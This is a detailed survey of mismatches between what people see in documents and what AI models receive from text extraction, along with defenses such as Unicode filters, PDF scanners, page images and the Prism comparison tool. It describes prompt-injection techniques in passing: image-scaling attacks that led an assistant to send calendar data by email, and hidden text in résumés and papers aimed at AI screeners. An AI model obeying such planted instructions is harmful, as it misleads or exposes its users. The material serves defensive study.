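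Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* how an attacker could exploit image resizing. One of their pictures shows sheep at full size and a wolf after resizing. The researchers also misled commercial image-recognition services. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits applied the idea to AI assistants in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. Its researchers prepared images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions after the assistant's software shrank them. In one demonstration, Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, read a user's calendar data and sent it to an outside email address. The result was more serious because the assistant had permission to use the necessary tools without asking for confirmation.

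An attacker who prepares such an image has to know or guess how the service resizes it, because an image made for one method and size may fail with another. Small print can be lost by accident with any resizing method when the smaller copy has too few pixels for the text.

### From different text to wrong answers

An extractor's mistake does harm only if it changes what someone does with the model's answer. To see whether products would repeat such mistakes, Li gave five test documents to four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Li prompted the assistants with "Summarize this file" and gave the agents a task suited to each document. Li counted a trial as misled if the answer used the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The table gives the number of misled trials out of ten.

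| Product | Hidden certification | Missing pressure limit | Number format | Reversed contract | "Unauthorized" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
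| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products were wrong in 64% of the 400 trials, and each product had at least one document that it got wrong in all ten attempts. The number format misled the most products. The reversed contract misled coding agents less often, because they can unpack a slide and look up where its text boxes are.

To check that extraction caused these errors, Li gave three models only the extracted text for the certification, the pressure limit and the word "unauthorized", as in the controlled test of the number format. Li left out the contract because its order depends on the extractor. As with the number format, every model was wrong in all ten trials when given markitdown's output from the misleading file and right every time when given text from a clean one. Only the extracted text differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused the errors.

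The product trials used only a few documents per scenario, partly because the chat assistants accept files only through their websites. The 64% rate applies to these documents and shouldn't be read as an estimate for office files in general. Li later made 28 more documents with different wording, values and hiding places. Markitdown misread all of them, and the three models were wrong in all 84 answers based on its output, so the effect doesn't depend on one carefully chosen file. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the chat assistants' answers, so some grading errors are possible.

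In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services on PDFs through their official APIs, asking for a summary of a page or a short answer from it. One page showed the review code LARK-27, but an extractor could return LARK-27XQ9. The number of such mismatches that the services exposed ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

A gap counted as exposed if at least one of ten attempts produced the false content, but most results were consistent across attempts. When the task was a short answer, 96 of the 100 exposed combinations of gap and service produced the false content in at least eight of ten attempts. For summaries, 65 of 69 did. As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gaps from the files but kept the visible text and the request unchanged. None of the 1,260 control runs produced a false claim or answer, so the models had not invented the false content themselves.

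### Why the same model can receive different text

Liu and Ming attribute the differences between services mainly to the software that takes in the file. They tested three Anthropic models of different sizes and abilities, and all three exposed the same 15 gaps. Accessing the same model through a different service sometimes changed the results. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exposed 15 through both Anthropic's API and Amazon's cloud, and 19 through its web chat.

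The problem also occurs when a model runs on the user's own computer. Ollama and LM Studio, which run models locally, passed on false or hidden content for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. But both returned the visible words when a file used ActualText, because their extractors don't support that feature.

Document length can also matter. Gemini's web chat exposed none of the gaps in documents of one, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that it worked from page images. When Liu and Ming put the same test pages at the end of 120-page documents, the chat exposed 21. They infer that the product switches to text extraction for long files, perhaps to save money, and they saw no notice telling users about it. A company that tested the product with a short sample would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its longer contracts.

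Liu and Ming had to infer much of this from outputs because the services don't disclose their software. Li's results for coding agents provide more direct evidence because the agents' steps were visible. GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex, which relied on standard extraction, were wrong in 86% and 82% of trials. Claude Code and Antigravity, which unpacked the files and inspected their parts, were wrong in 24% and 22%. Antigravity used a smaller model than Claude Code but did about as well.

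The choice of model can affect what input is processed. Li tested four models in Notion, a document application, and each started with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only that text and were misled by all five documents. Grok 4.6 also called a vision model to look at the rendered page and was misled by none of them. When a model can request another view of a file, the input depends partly on whether it does so.

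These product results can go out of date. GPT-5.5 exposed three fewer gaps than GPT-5.4, and a company can change its file handling without renaming the model or telling customers. The PDF tests also used short files made for testing. To try a more realistic file, Liu and Ming moved 14 of the gaps into an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. For each gap, at least one of six text extractors still picked it up.

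### Accidents and attacks

The features behind these mismatches are common in ordinary files. Li searched 2,229 Office files (917 spreadsheets, 1,000 Word documents and 312 presentations) from a research collection and national open-data portals.

| Format | Feature | Share of files | Possible effect on the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | Number format that materially changes the displayed value | 7% | Different value |
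| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% | Extra content |
| Excel | Hidden row | 5% | Extra content |
| Word | Footer | 56% | Missing content |
| Word | Header | 24% | Missing content |
| Word | Footnote | 13% | Missing content |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% | Extra content |
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% | Extra content |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% | Extra content |

The percentages show how often a mismatch could occur, but the extractor determines whether one does. Whether it matters depends on the contents and the question. A missing footer with a department's address rarely changes an answer, but a missing one with a pressure limit is more likely to. Private companies may format their files differently from the organizations in this sample.

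Ordinary PDFs can also contain accidental faults that could make text extraction unreliable. Liu and Ming found font problems of this kind in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. All 30 of the findings they inspected by hand were harmless, and most came from TeX, a typesetting system popular with scientists. Only 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web had such font problems. Hidden or replaced text was rarer than font problems in the papers, and hidden text and replaced text each appeared in fewer than one in 200 of the web files.

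An attacker can use the same features as an honest author. Li mentions job applicants who hide text in their résumés for the software that screens them, and researchers who put white or tiny instructions in papers to influence AI-assisted peer review. The file's structure alone is often not enough to tell these cases from innocent ones. A warning about every presentation with speaker notes would flag 71% of the presentations in Li's sample.

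The manager approved $1,000, and the accountant's motive doesn't change what the model received, but it does affect how well a correction will last. If the accountant made the spreadsheet honestly, an extractor that applies number formats will fix the error for similar files. An attacker can switch to a footer, an invisible character or another feature that the new extractor still gets wrong.

The prevalence figures can help predict accidental differences but not deliberate ones. A company that processes thousands of ordinary spreadsheets could use Li's 7% as a rough first guess at how many contain a value its software might misread. It couldn't use that figure to estimate how many attacks to expect, because an attacker chooses both the document and the place in it where a change will matter most.

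## Filtering hidden characters, encodings and obfuscated text

One way to deal with a deceptive document is to check its text before the model receives it. A thorough filter decodes the bytes into code points, removes or rejects any on a blocklist, normalizes the text, replaces look-alike letters with a single form, decodes passages written in common encodings, and classifies the result as acceptable or suspicious.

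A cleaning filter passes on the rewritten text, while a blocking filter passes on either the original or nothing. Some blocking filters test a cleaned copy. If the copy seems harmless, the model receives the original with all its hidden characters.

### One string through the six steps

In a line that appears on screen as "A fine cat says aGVsbG8=", the "fi" could be a ligature, a single character that combines two letters. The "a" in "cat" could be Cyrillic, and an invisible zero-width space could follow the "t". The last word is "hello" in Base64.

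| Step | Result | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the bytes | 29 bytes of UTF-8 become characters | 24 |
| Remove listed code points | The zero-width space disappears | 23 |
| Normalize to Form KC | The ligature becomes "f" and "i" | 24 |
| Replace look-alikes | The Cyrillic letter becomes a Latin "a" | 24 |
| Decode encodings | The filter makes a second copy, which ends in "hello" | 24 and 21 |
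| Classify | Neither copy matches a forbidden pattern, so the line passes | 24 and 21 |

The cleaned line looks the same as the original but takes up 24 bytes instead of 29, so the two have different digests.

The first step can go wrong if the bytes are not valid UTF-8. One program may drop the invalid bytes while another inserts a placeholder, so the filter could check different text from what the tokenizer receives. Rejecting such input avoids the problem.

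The filter may also have to repeat some steps. Web pages can represent a character with an HTML entity, a short code made of visible characters. If an entity stands for a zero-width space, the fifth step produces an invisible character after the second step has finished. An author can also put one encoding inside another. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which examines attacks on AI agents that make payments, says that catching these cases requires running the decoders until nothing changes and rescanning the text at every level.

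### Removing listed characters

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives code for deleting invisible tag characters. These characters occupy a range of 128 code points, so a program can find them easily. But one version of the code, which AWS says is commonly proposed online, makes only one pass through the text, and in Java this can leave a tag character behind.

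Java stores each tag character as two 16-bit halves, called surrogates. If a stray first half comes before a complete pair and a stray second half comes after it, deleting the pair joins the stray halves into a new tag character. Deleting "ab" once from "aabb" likewise leaves "ab". AWS's Java code therefore repeats the deletion until nothing changes, and also deletes stray halves. The Python version needs only one pass because Python doesn't join the halves.

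Even the corrected Java code also deletes some rare Chinese characters. It checks for unpaired surrogates by looking only at the last 16 bits of each code point, and the last 16 bits of these characters fall in the surrogate range.

Cisco recommends deleting Unicode tag characters or detecting them with a rule for YARA, a pattern-matching tool. The rule flags any text with more than ten tag characters, so it misses a hidden message of ten letters. It also flags any message with two English flag emoji, because each contains six tag characters. Deleting tag characters may cause models to interpret the flags of England, Scotland and Wales as plain black flags, according to AWS.

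AWS also suggests a setting in its Bedrock service that blocks messages containing tag characters rather than removing the characters. AWS advises customers to test the setting on their normal traffic for false positives. Both companies warn that handling tag characters doesn't stop other ways of disguising text.

A broader filter deletes every character that Unicode classifies as a format character, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) does in a system for detecting AI-written text. This removes zero-width characters and those that control text direction. On its own, this rule would miss variation selectors, which change the appearance of the preceding character, because Unicode classifies them as marks.

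Cleaning works well on the characters it covers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on text altered to confuse AI-text detectors. Cleaning exactly restored the original bytes of 97% of the documents with added zero-width characters. One detector mislabeled 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-generated when those characters were present, but only 1.0% after cleaning.

### Normalization and look-alike letters

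Normalization reduces the number of ways to write the same phrase, so the filter needs fewer patterns to recognize it. Form C merges the two encodings of é, and Form KC also converts ligatures, fractions and full-width letters (wide Latin letters used in East Asian text). The Unicode Consortium compares Form KC to converting text to capitals, which can help identify the text's core meaning but isn't always appropriate.

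Unicode normalization Form KC can change an amount, for example by turning $10⁹ into $109. A filter that needs Form KC to recognize disguised phrases can therefore apply it to a copy of the text, check that copy, and pass on the text itself in Form C.

Normalization doesn't help against look-alike letters from other alphabets. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), such letters fooled an AI-text detector 41% of the time, both before and after normalization to Form KC. The researchers therefore added a separate table of common look-alikes.

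The Unicode Consortium maintains a much longer list as part of its security standard. Programs use it to compute a *skeleton*, a simplified version of a string. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable* documents one such program, which normalizes the string to Form D, removes ignorable characters, replaces each look-alike with its listed counterpart and normalizes again. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. The word "cat" written with a Cyrillic "a" has the same skeleton as ordinary "cat", so a website can refuse to register it as a user name if someone already has the ordinary version.

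A skeleton is useful for comparing strings but unsuitable as cleaned text. The MetaCPAN documentation for a Perl implementation warns that programs should not display, store or transmit it. Unicode's list of confusable characters maps the digit 1 to the letter "l" and the digit 0 to the letter "O", so the skeleton of 1000 is "lOOO". A cleaning filter that used the full list would corrupt any number containing a 0 or 1.

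In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the full Unicode list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for a shorter table. But the full list also led four of the nine AI-text detectors tested to wrongly flag more human writing as AI-generated, while the shorter table did so for none.

The list, which has about 6,565 mappings according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, can also conflict with normalization. It maps the old long s, "ſ", to "f", which it resembles, but Form KC turns it into an ordinary "s", so the result depends on which step runs first. The list also maps individual characters, so it doesn't cover a pair of letters such as "cl" that together resemble a "d", as paultendo points out in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

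### Decoding and classifying the text

It is often uncertain whether a passage is encoded. The word "cash" is valid Base64, for example, although it decodes to bytes that form no readable text. A filter that replaced every valid Base64 string with its decoded form would destroy ordinary words, so it is safer to keep the original and test the decoded version separately.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a working filter for this protocol, which connects models to tools. The filter normalizes the text, replaces look-alike characters and decodes seven common encodings, including Base64 and HTML entities. It then tests four versions of each input: the original, a normalized version, one with repeated characters shortened, and one in lower case.

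The filter compares each version with 93 patterns for attempts to redirect a model, reveal its prompt, misuse its tools or steal data. It also calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 from these matches and from words such as "ignore", "password" and "policy". Words common in ordinary requests, such as "debug" and "explain", suppress weak signals. The filter flags an input if it identifies a type of attack or if the risk score is above 50.

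Such patterns can detect a hidden command but may miss a false statement. The hidden certification claim in Li's compliance report contained no instructions, so a filter for commands could classify it as ordinary text.

A filter's decoders also determine what it can detect. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* caught look-alike and zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML entities. It missed instructions written in Base64 or in the percent codes used in web addresses because it had no decoder for them.

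Some filters look for several signs of tampering at once. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defense for software that screens job applications, checks for markup that hides text, format characters, words that mix Latin letters with another alphabet, and passages that address the evaluator. The most serious finding affects the risk score most, and each further finding adds less, so several weak findings can't push a document to the top of the scale. The researchers chose this rule partly because a false positive can harm a real applicant.

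Cleaning web pages may also cause an application that searches them to miss useful content. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) warns of this risk, but reports that cleaning the pages made models less likely to follow planted instructions.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a filter for the data that tools return to an AI agent caught 99.53% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, with no false positives. This is strong evidence that the filter works on that fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can write new ones.

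### Filters for PDF files

A PDF filter can examine the file itself, where the settings for text size, color and position are still available. Among the extractors that Liu and Ming tested, only OpenDataLoader advertised built-in protection against hidden instructions. It removed text hidden in three of the study's 11 ways: text of almost no size, text flattened to zero height and text on layers that the viewer had switched off. It let through the other eight, including white text, transparent text and text beyond the edge of the page.

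Kimi K2.6, a commercial model with its own file service, removed most of the separate hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters on the same line as visible text. Those characters could be enough to change a reference number or an amount.

OpenAI and Microsoft may have added narrower filters. The three gaps that no longer appeared with GPT-5.5 all involved text that was off the page, almost too small to see, or flattened. Microsoft's Azure service, running GPT-5.4, blocked the same three and one change of reading order. In both cases, replacement text still reached the model.

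Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that inspects a PDF's structure for features that can make the extracted text differ from the displayed page. These include replacement text, text that the viewer does not draw, hidden layers, an ambiguous reading order and incomplete font information. Its rules triggered on test files for all 25 gaps. Liu and Ming wrote each rule to detect one of those gaps, so the result confirms that the rules work but doesn't show how many unfamiliar gaps the rules would catch.

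A comparison with another open-source tool is more informative. The scanner flagged five of that tool's seven sample attacks and missed the two that used metadata and zero-width characters, which were outside its scope. The other tool detected only six of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps.

The scanner also flagged many harmless files. It found an ambiguous reading order in 3.08% of the academic papers and 1.53% of the web PDFs, because columns and tables are common. A publisher that blocked every paper with a font problem would have rejected about 320 of the 4,722. Liu and Ming therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine more closely.

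The scanner is fast enough for this purpose. It took less than 0.3 seconds per paper on average, while rendering the pages and reading them with text-recognition software took more than 20 seconds. At those speeds, scanning the whole collection would take less than 24 minutes, while rendering and reading it would take more than 26 hours.

### Why a pass does not establish identity

Suppose a document passes a good text filter and a PDF scanner. A company might conclude that the model received what the reviewer saw, but there are three reasons to doubt this:

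1. A filter catches only the differences that its rules cover.
2. No list of rules covers every difference that could occur.
3. Some differences involve no hidden or disguised text.

A filter made of fixed rules catches only the attacks its designers listed, but a trained classifier can sometimes recognize others. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) studied a small model that chooses between named options. Training it on some kinds of attack cut the success rate of new kinds of misleading sentence from 33% to 3%. Training helped much less against unusual characters, where the share of correct answers lost to them fell only from 25% to 20%. A classifier can therefore extend a filter's coverage, but it makes the filter's limits harder to predict.

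Khan and P wrote a cleaning filter using four families of attack and fixed its code before seeing results on any others. The filter reduced the success of the original attacks by 72%, but reduced the success of new misleading sentences by only 27%. An attacker who could try 34 versions and keep the best one succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 18% for an average version. A separate detector, set to a false alarm rate of 5%, had rates between 8% and 18% on new types of data. All the texts were synthetic and the models were variants of one small system, so these percentages may not apply to document assistants. But the experiment shows how much a filter's results can depend on whether its designers knew the attacks in advance.

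A complete list of invisible characters is hard to define because whether a character is visible depends on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* tested all 235 characters that Unicode classifies as control or format characters by displaying each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Only 130 were invisible in all three. The others produced a visible shape or changed the layout in at least one. The researchers caution that some of the 130 may be visible in other programs.

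Software also differs in which of these characters it keeps. When the researchers put the 130 characters in a PDF, an extractor recovered 20 with one font and two with another. Copying the text from the PDF with the first font preserved 19 characters in Chrome and none in Firefox. The researchers tested six procedures for preparing training data. Five removed none of the characters, and the sixth removed seven. When asked to repeat the characters, DeepSeek returned all 130 and ChatGPT returned 32. ChatGPT may have removed the others before or after the model ran, so the test doesn't show which characters the model received.

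The third premise is the easiest to confirm. Li's reversed contract contains only visible words in ordinary letters, so a filter that checks each letter of "Client indemnifies Contractor" will find nothing wrong.

The conclusion follows from the first and third premises alone. Even if the filter had a complete list of hidden characters, a document could pass and still give the model a different contract from the one the reviewer read.

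### Listing what to allow

The filters described so far mostly use deny-lists, which specify the content to remove or reject. An allow-list specifies the permitted characters and rejects everything else. This is the strongest answer to the second premise, because it automatically rejects unfamiliar invisible characters, including any that Unicode adds later.

For instance, an application might accept only the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Of these, only the space has no visible shape. Extra spaces at the end of a line could still hide information, but the filter can replace each run of spaces with a single space. Nothing can then remain hidden at the character level from a reviewer whose software displays the text normally.

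Such a short list would suit a field for an account number, but it would reject "Pay £5" and any name containing an é. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) offers a longer one for identifiers, such as user names and web addresses. It permits characters in widespread modern use and restricts invisible, obsolete and highly specialized ones. An application starts with the set C of characters that its identifiers can contain and reduces it to

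C′ = (C ∩ Allowed) ∪ Exception

C′ contains every character in C that Unicode allows in identifiers, plus any exceptions the developer needs, such as the dollar sign. The standard restricts only identifiers, because many of the excluded characters have legitimate uses in ordinary documents.

Some languages need invisible characters to spell words correctly. One Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two neighboring characters from connecting, and "names of" without it. A filter that deletes the non-joiner therefore gives the model a different word from the one a Persian-speaking reviewer read. Malayalam also needs the non-joiner in some words, and the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner, which has the opposite effect.

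Many emoji depend on joiners too. The emoji for a woman working in technology consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures. A filter that rejects the message avoids changing its meaning but prevents the sender from using that emoji.

As a compromise, the Unicode standard allows these characters in identifiers only where the script needs them. For example, it allows a non-joiner in Persian between letters that would otherwise connect. But a joining character can meet these conditions and still make no visible difference in a particular font. According to the standard, more advanced programs can reject such cases, but they then need detailed rules for each script.

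An allow-list can therefore prevent almost all character-level discrepancies in English account numbers, but doing the same for documents in many languages takes much more work. It doesn't affect the third premise in either case, because a reordered sentence or a wrong number can consist entirely of permitted characters.

### The budget spreadsheet

Filters have practical advantages, although passing one is only weak evidence that the model processed the same input the human reviewed. Rule-based cleaning adds almost no delay, and an application developer can install it without help from the model provider. It also runs before the model does, so it can stop a hidden instruction before it causes an assistant to send an email or delete a file, whereas a log would reveal the instruction only afterward.

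The budget spreadsheet passes all six steps, so the filter lets 1000000 through even though the manager approved $1,000. The extracted text is valid UTF-8 and has no invisible characters. Normalization leaves the number unchanged because it is ASCII. The number contains no letters from another alphabet, no encoded message and no instruction to the model. Even an allow-list that permitted only digits would accept it.

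A filter that examined the original file could do better by flagging any number format that changes a displayed value. It would catch this budget, but it would also flag honest files, since Li found such formats in 7% of ordinary spreadsheets. Removing the format wouldn't help, because the manager would then see a different page from the one she approved. Someone would have to open each flagged file and compare the number on the screen with the number in the extracted text.

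## Comparing the human view with the model's view

Software can compare the reviewer's page with the model's text for every file, without relying on a list of suspicious features. An application can also give the reviewer and the model the same material, either by showing the reviewer the text the model will receive or by giving the model an image of the page the reviewer saw.

### Showing the reviewer the model's text

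The application runs the extractor, saves the text and shows it to the reviewer before the model receives it. In the budget case, the manager would see 1000000 where Excel had displayed $1,000. The application then has to send the model that same saved text. If it runs the extraction again, or lets a coding agent open the file, the model may receive something the manager never saw.

An ordinary text box is not enough, because it leaves invisible characters invisible. Many programs can replace them with escape sequences, short codes made of ordinary characters. JSON, a common data format, can represent a zero-width space as `\u200b`, where 200b is the code point in base 16. Some programs escape every character outside ASCII, which turns "Pay £5" into this:

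```
Pay \u00a35
```

Escaping every non-ASCII character exposes all the invisible characters and look-alike letters among them. A Cyrillic "a", for example, appears as `\u0430`. But escaping also makes most of the world's languages unreadable, and a hurried reader could mistake "£5", which becomes `\u00a35`, for a payment of 35. A four-letter Persian word becomes 24 characters. The twelve invisible tag characters in Language Log's example become 144, because JSON uses two six-character codes for each, and the reviewer still can't tell that they spell "Language Log".

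A more readable display shows ordinary text unchanged, marks invisible characters by name and converts tag characters to the letters they correspond to. The developer has to decide which characters to mark. Whether a character is visible depends on the reviewer's font and software, so it is safer to mark everything except characters known to be visible in the display's own font. The display must also distinguish its own markers from identical words typed in the document. JSON handles this by writing a literal backslash as two backslashes. A program can check that the display has lost nothing by converting it back and comparing the result with the original text.

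A token-level display also shows where the tokenizer splits the text. With Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the budget total would appear as 100|000|0. It could have exposed the missing tokenizer in Bayizere's medical classifier, which turned every word into the same unknown token. But the splits make the total harder to read, and some tokens have no readable form because they contain only part of a character's bytes. The display suits a developer testing an application better than a manager approving a budget.

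Even without any codes, extracted text can be hard to review. A seven-digit number without commas is easy to misread, a table may lose its alignment, and crossed-out words can look like ordinary ones. The reviewer also has to read the document a second time. Li did not test how many mismatches people would notice by reading extracted text, and neither did Liu and Ming.

Liu and Ming found that test files can reveal how a service reads PDFs even when it hides the extracted text. They made a four-page PDF from which different extractors return different text, and the combined results gave each of the 16 programs they studied a unique signature. Two short test files were enough to distinguish seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework for building AI applications. A customer could upload such files and ask the model what they contain.

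The answers show how a service behaves but don't identify its exact software, because the service may clean up or split the text after extraction. They can still be more informative than what the product displays about itself. In one case, Kimi's web chat gave an answer inconsistent with the extraction tool it appeared to be using.

### Giving the model an image of the page

Liu and Ming consider page images the strongest defense against mismatches in a PDF's text, as long as the platform uses them consistently. A hidden paragraph isn't visible on the page, so a model that receives only an image can't read it. But images solve the whole problem only if the model receives nothing else from the file, the image matches the page the reviewer saw, and the model reads it correctly.

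Some services send the text as well. According to OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs*, its API extracts text and page images from a PDF and sends both to models that accept images. Developers can choose how detailed the images are, but OpenAI notes that the text is included either way. The model may therefore receive a hidden paragraph alongside an image that lacks it, with no indication of which is correct. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.4 exposed more gaps through this API than any other service, so any images it received gave little protection.

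The API sends the model only the text from Word and PowerPoint files. For a spreadsheet, it reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. A total in row 1,200 could therefore be missing from the input, and no reviewer has approved the summary.

A service can also stop relying on page images without telling the user, as Gemini's web chat appeared to do with 120-page PDFs. At that length, all 14 gaps that hide or replace text appeared, as did seven of the 11 that involve reading order or fonts. Cost is the likely reason, since every page adds an image and Li estimates that reading images costs about 100 times as much as extracting text. A company that depends on page images should test the service with documents as long as the ones it normally sends, or render the pages itself and send only the images.

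The image may also differ from the page the reviewer saw. One of the two rendering programs Li used misreads the budget's number format, so an image made with it could show the model a different total from the one in Excel. An image can also contain text that people can't see. Murray (2025) describes *PhantomLint*, a tool for finding hidden prompts, and reports that text-recognition software could read almost-white letters on a white background. Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to make the software's reading more like a person's. A model that accepts images might read such letters too.

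Models can also answer less accurately when they read text from an image. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, each presented both as ordinary text and as an image of that text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 80.3% with images, but GPT-5.2's fell from 69.5% to 57.8%. In preliminary tests on two smaller models, very small type and a handwriting-style font made the results worse.

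*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven sets of questions and found a much larger effect from fonts in some of the tests. Changing the font alone could shift a model's accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of a set of school math problems given as text but only 31% given as images, while GPT-5.2 solved about 96% both ways.

Sun and colleagues then examined more than 4,000 errors and concluded that misreading wasn't the main cause. When the models received images, their answers were 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the working. They also had models transcribe an image and then answer from the transcript in a separate request, which raised the math score of one model, InternVL3-8B, from 43% to 88%. A wrong answer about a page image is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the page.

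Reading errors still matter when the answer depends on one character. The overall quality of a model's transcripts correlated only weakly with its accuracy (0.238). Sun and colleagues suggest that a few crucial characters, such as a mathematical operator, may matter more than the general error rate. A single wrong digit in a budget could also change the answer.

On real pages, GPT-5.2 answered 77% of questions about scientific papers correctly from page images and 52% from text, but it answered 72% of questions about Wikipedia pages correctly from images and 98% from text. Newer models may do better. Anyone relying on page images should test their chosen model on the kind of document it will process.

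Images also make the model's input harder to check. A reviewer can search extracted text for a number such as 1000000 to see whether the model received it. If the application sent an image, the reviewer can confirm which pixels it sent but can't look up how the model interpreted them. A transcript from the model is another output and may contain its own mistakes.

### Comparing extracted text with the page

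The third approach leaves both views as they are and looks for differences between them. Murray's tool does this for PDFs and web pages in four steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and looks for phrases that resemble common hidden prompts, such as "recommend accepting this paper".
2. For each suspicious block, it makes an image of the part of the page where the text should appear.
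3. It reads that image with text-recognition software.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

The tool works without information about how the author hid the words. It found the hidden prompts in all 26 documents that Murray made for testing and in all 113 real ones, which included résumés and research papers. Murray found many of the real documents by searching for phrases like those on the tool's own list, so this result is weak evidence of how well the tool detects prompts with unfamiliar wording.

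The tool raised three alarms among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference. All three were false and came after the text-recognition software misread foreign letters or very small type. Murray wanted few false alarms because reviewers who receive too many start ignoring them. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper, or almost 62 hours for the whole collection.

The phrase check keeps false alarms rare, but it also limits what the tool can find. Like a filter for commands, the tool would probably miss the hidden security certification. It also looks only for extracted words that are missing from the image, so it would not detect a footer that the extractor dropped, or the reversed contract, whose words are all on the page. A general comparison has to check for additions and omissions, and compare values and order.

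The comparison also has to use the text that the model will receive. Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF first. If someone did the same with the budget, the converter would normally apply the number format, so both the PDF's text and its image would show $1,000. The comparison would find no difference, even though an assistant that opened the original spreadsheet with markitdown would still receive 1000000.

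The checking software also needs the original file. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text discards the positions and visibility settings that could show that a reader never saw a passage. They tested a detector that uses this information along with the extracted text. On 2,919 computer-generated PDFs, a third with hidden instructions and the rest harmless, it scored 0.960 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. They caution that this result doesn't show that the detector would work as well on real documents.

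### How Prism rebuilds the human view

Li developed Prism to compare the human's and the model's views of Office files without rendering every page. The Office Open XML standard specifies how to tell whether a paragraph is hidden and how a number format changes a value, so a program can compute much of the human view directly from the file. This is faster than rendering the page and avoids the errors of any one rendering program. Prism uses a second component for the parts of the layout that the standard doesn't specify.

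The first component, the *static interpreter*, computes its version of the human view, C(f), from the file f:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

The operations run from the inside out:

- *atoms* collects the pieces of content, such as cells, stretches of text and text boxes, from the relevant parts of the file.
- *visible* removes the pieces that the default view hides.
- *display* applies formats to stored values.
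- *order* puts the pieces into reading order.
- *serialize* joins them into one text.

For the budget, *atoms* collects the stored 1,000,000 from cell B9 along with its style number. *Visible* keeps the cell because it isn't hidden. *Display* uses the style number to look up the format, finds the comma at the end and divides the value by one thousand. The last two operations put $1,000 in its place among the other cells.

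Deciding what is visible can require information from several parts of the file. Prism removes white text only if the page behind it is also white, so a white heading on a blue background stays. It includes a footer only if the body of the document refers to it. Some files store two versions of the same content for compatibility with different programs, and Prism keeps the one that modern programs should display according to the standard.

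The order of operations also prevents some errors. In the document where a hidden "un" comes before "authorized", *visible* removes it before *serialize* joins the rest, so the model receives "authorized".

The standard doesn't define a reading order for floating text boxes in Word, so Prism uses a rule of thumb. If the vertical positions of boxes differ by less than about six points (a twelfth of an inch), it treats them as one line and reads them from left to right. An attacker could move a box slightly further than that while a person still saw a single line. Prism passes any box it can't place to the second component.

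### Rendering the rest with several programs

The second component, the *render oracle*, draws the document with LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, then has a vision model transcribe each image in reading order. Prism uses that order if the two transcripts agree on it, and otherwise marks that part of the document as ambiguous. This is useful for files such as Li's contract with a floating "not", where the position of one box determines whether the contract is valid.

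The static interpreter has already determined values and visibility, and the render oracle can't change them. The rendering program that misreads the budget's number format therefore can't change the total.

Both programs could produce the same wrong order. They were developed separately, but Li notes that they may share assumptions or errors. Neither is Microsoft Office, so their output could also differ from what the reviewer saw in Word or PowerPoint. The same vision model reads both images and could make the same mistake twice. The page might also contain visible text meant to influence how the model transcribes it, a risk that Li leaves to future work.

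An application can replace its extractor with Prism, so that the model receives only C(f), or it can keep its extractor and use Prism to check the output for hidden additions, missing content, and changed values or order. Li recommends the second approach for coding agents, because they choose their own tools for opening files.

The checker ignores changes in the order of whole lines because many presentations store their text in an unusual order for harmless reasons. It can therefore miss a reversal like the one in Li's contract if each text box forms its own line. Replacing the extractor avoids this problem because the render oracle then determines the order.

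### Tests of Prism

Prism recovered the human view in all five of Li's attack scenarios. The static interpreter also recovered the human view of all 28 additional files that markitdown had misread, seven for each of four kinds of mismatch. These files included percentages, figures in millions, text in headers and white text on a white page. Three models that had answered all 84 questions wrongly from markitdown's text answered all of them correctly from Prism's.

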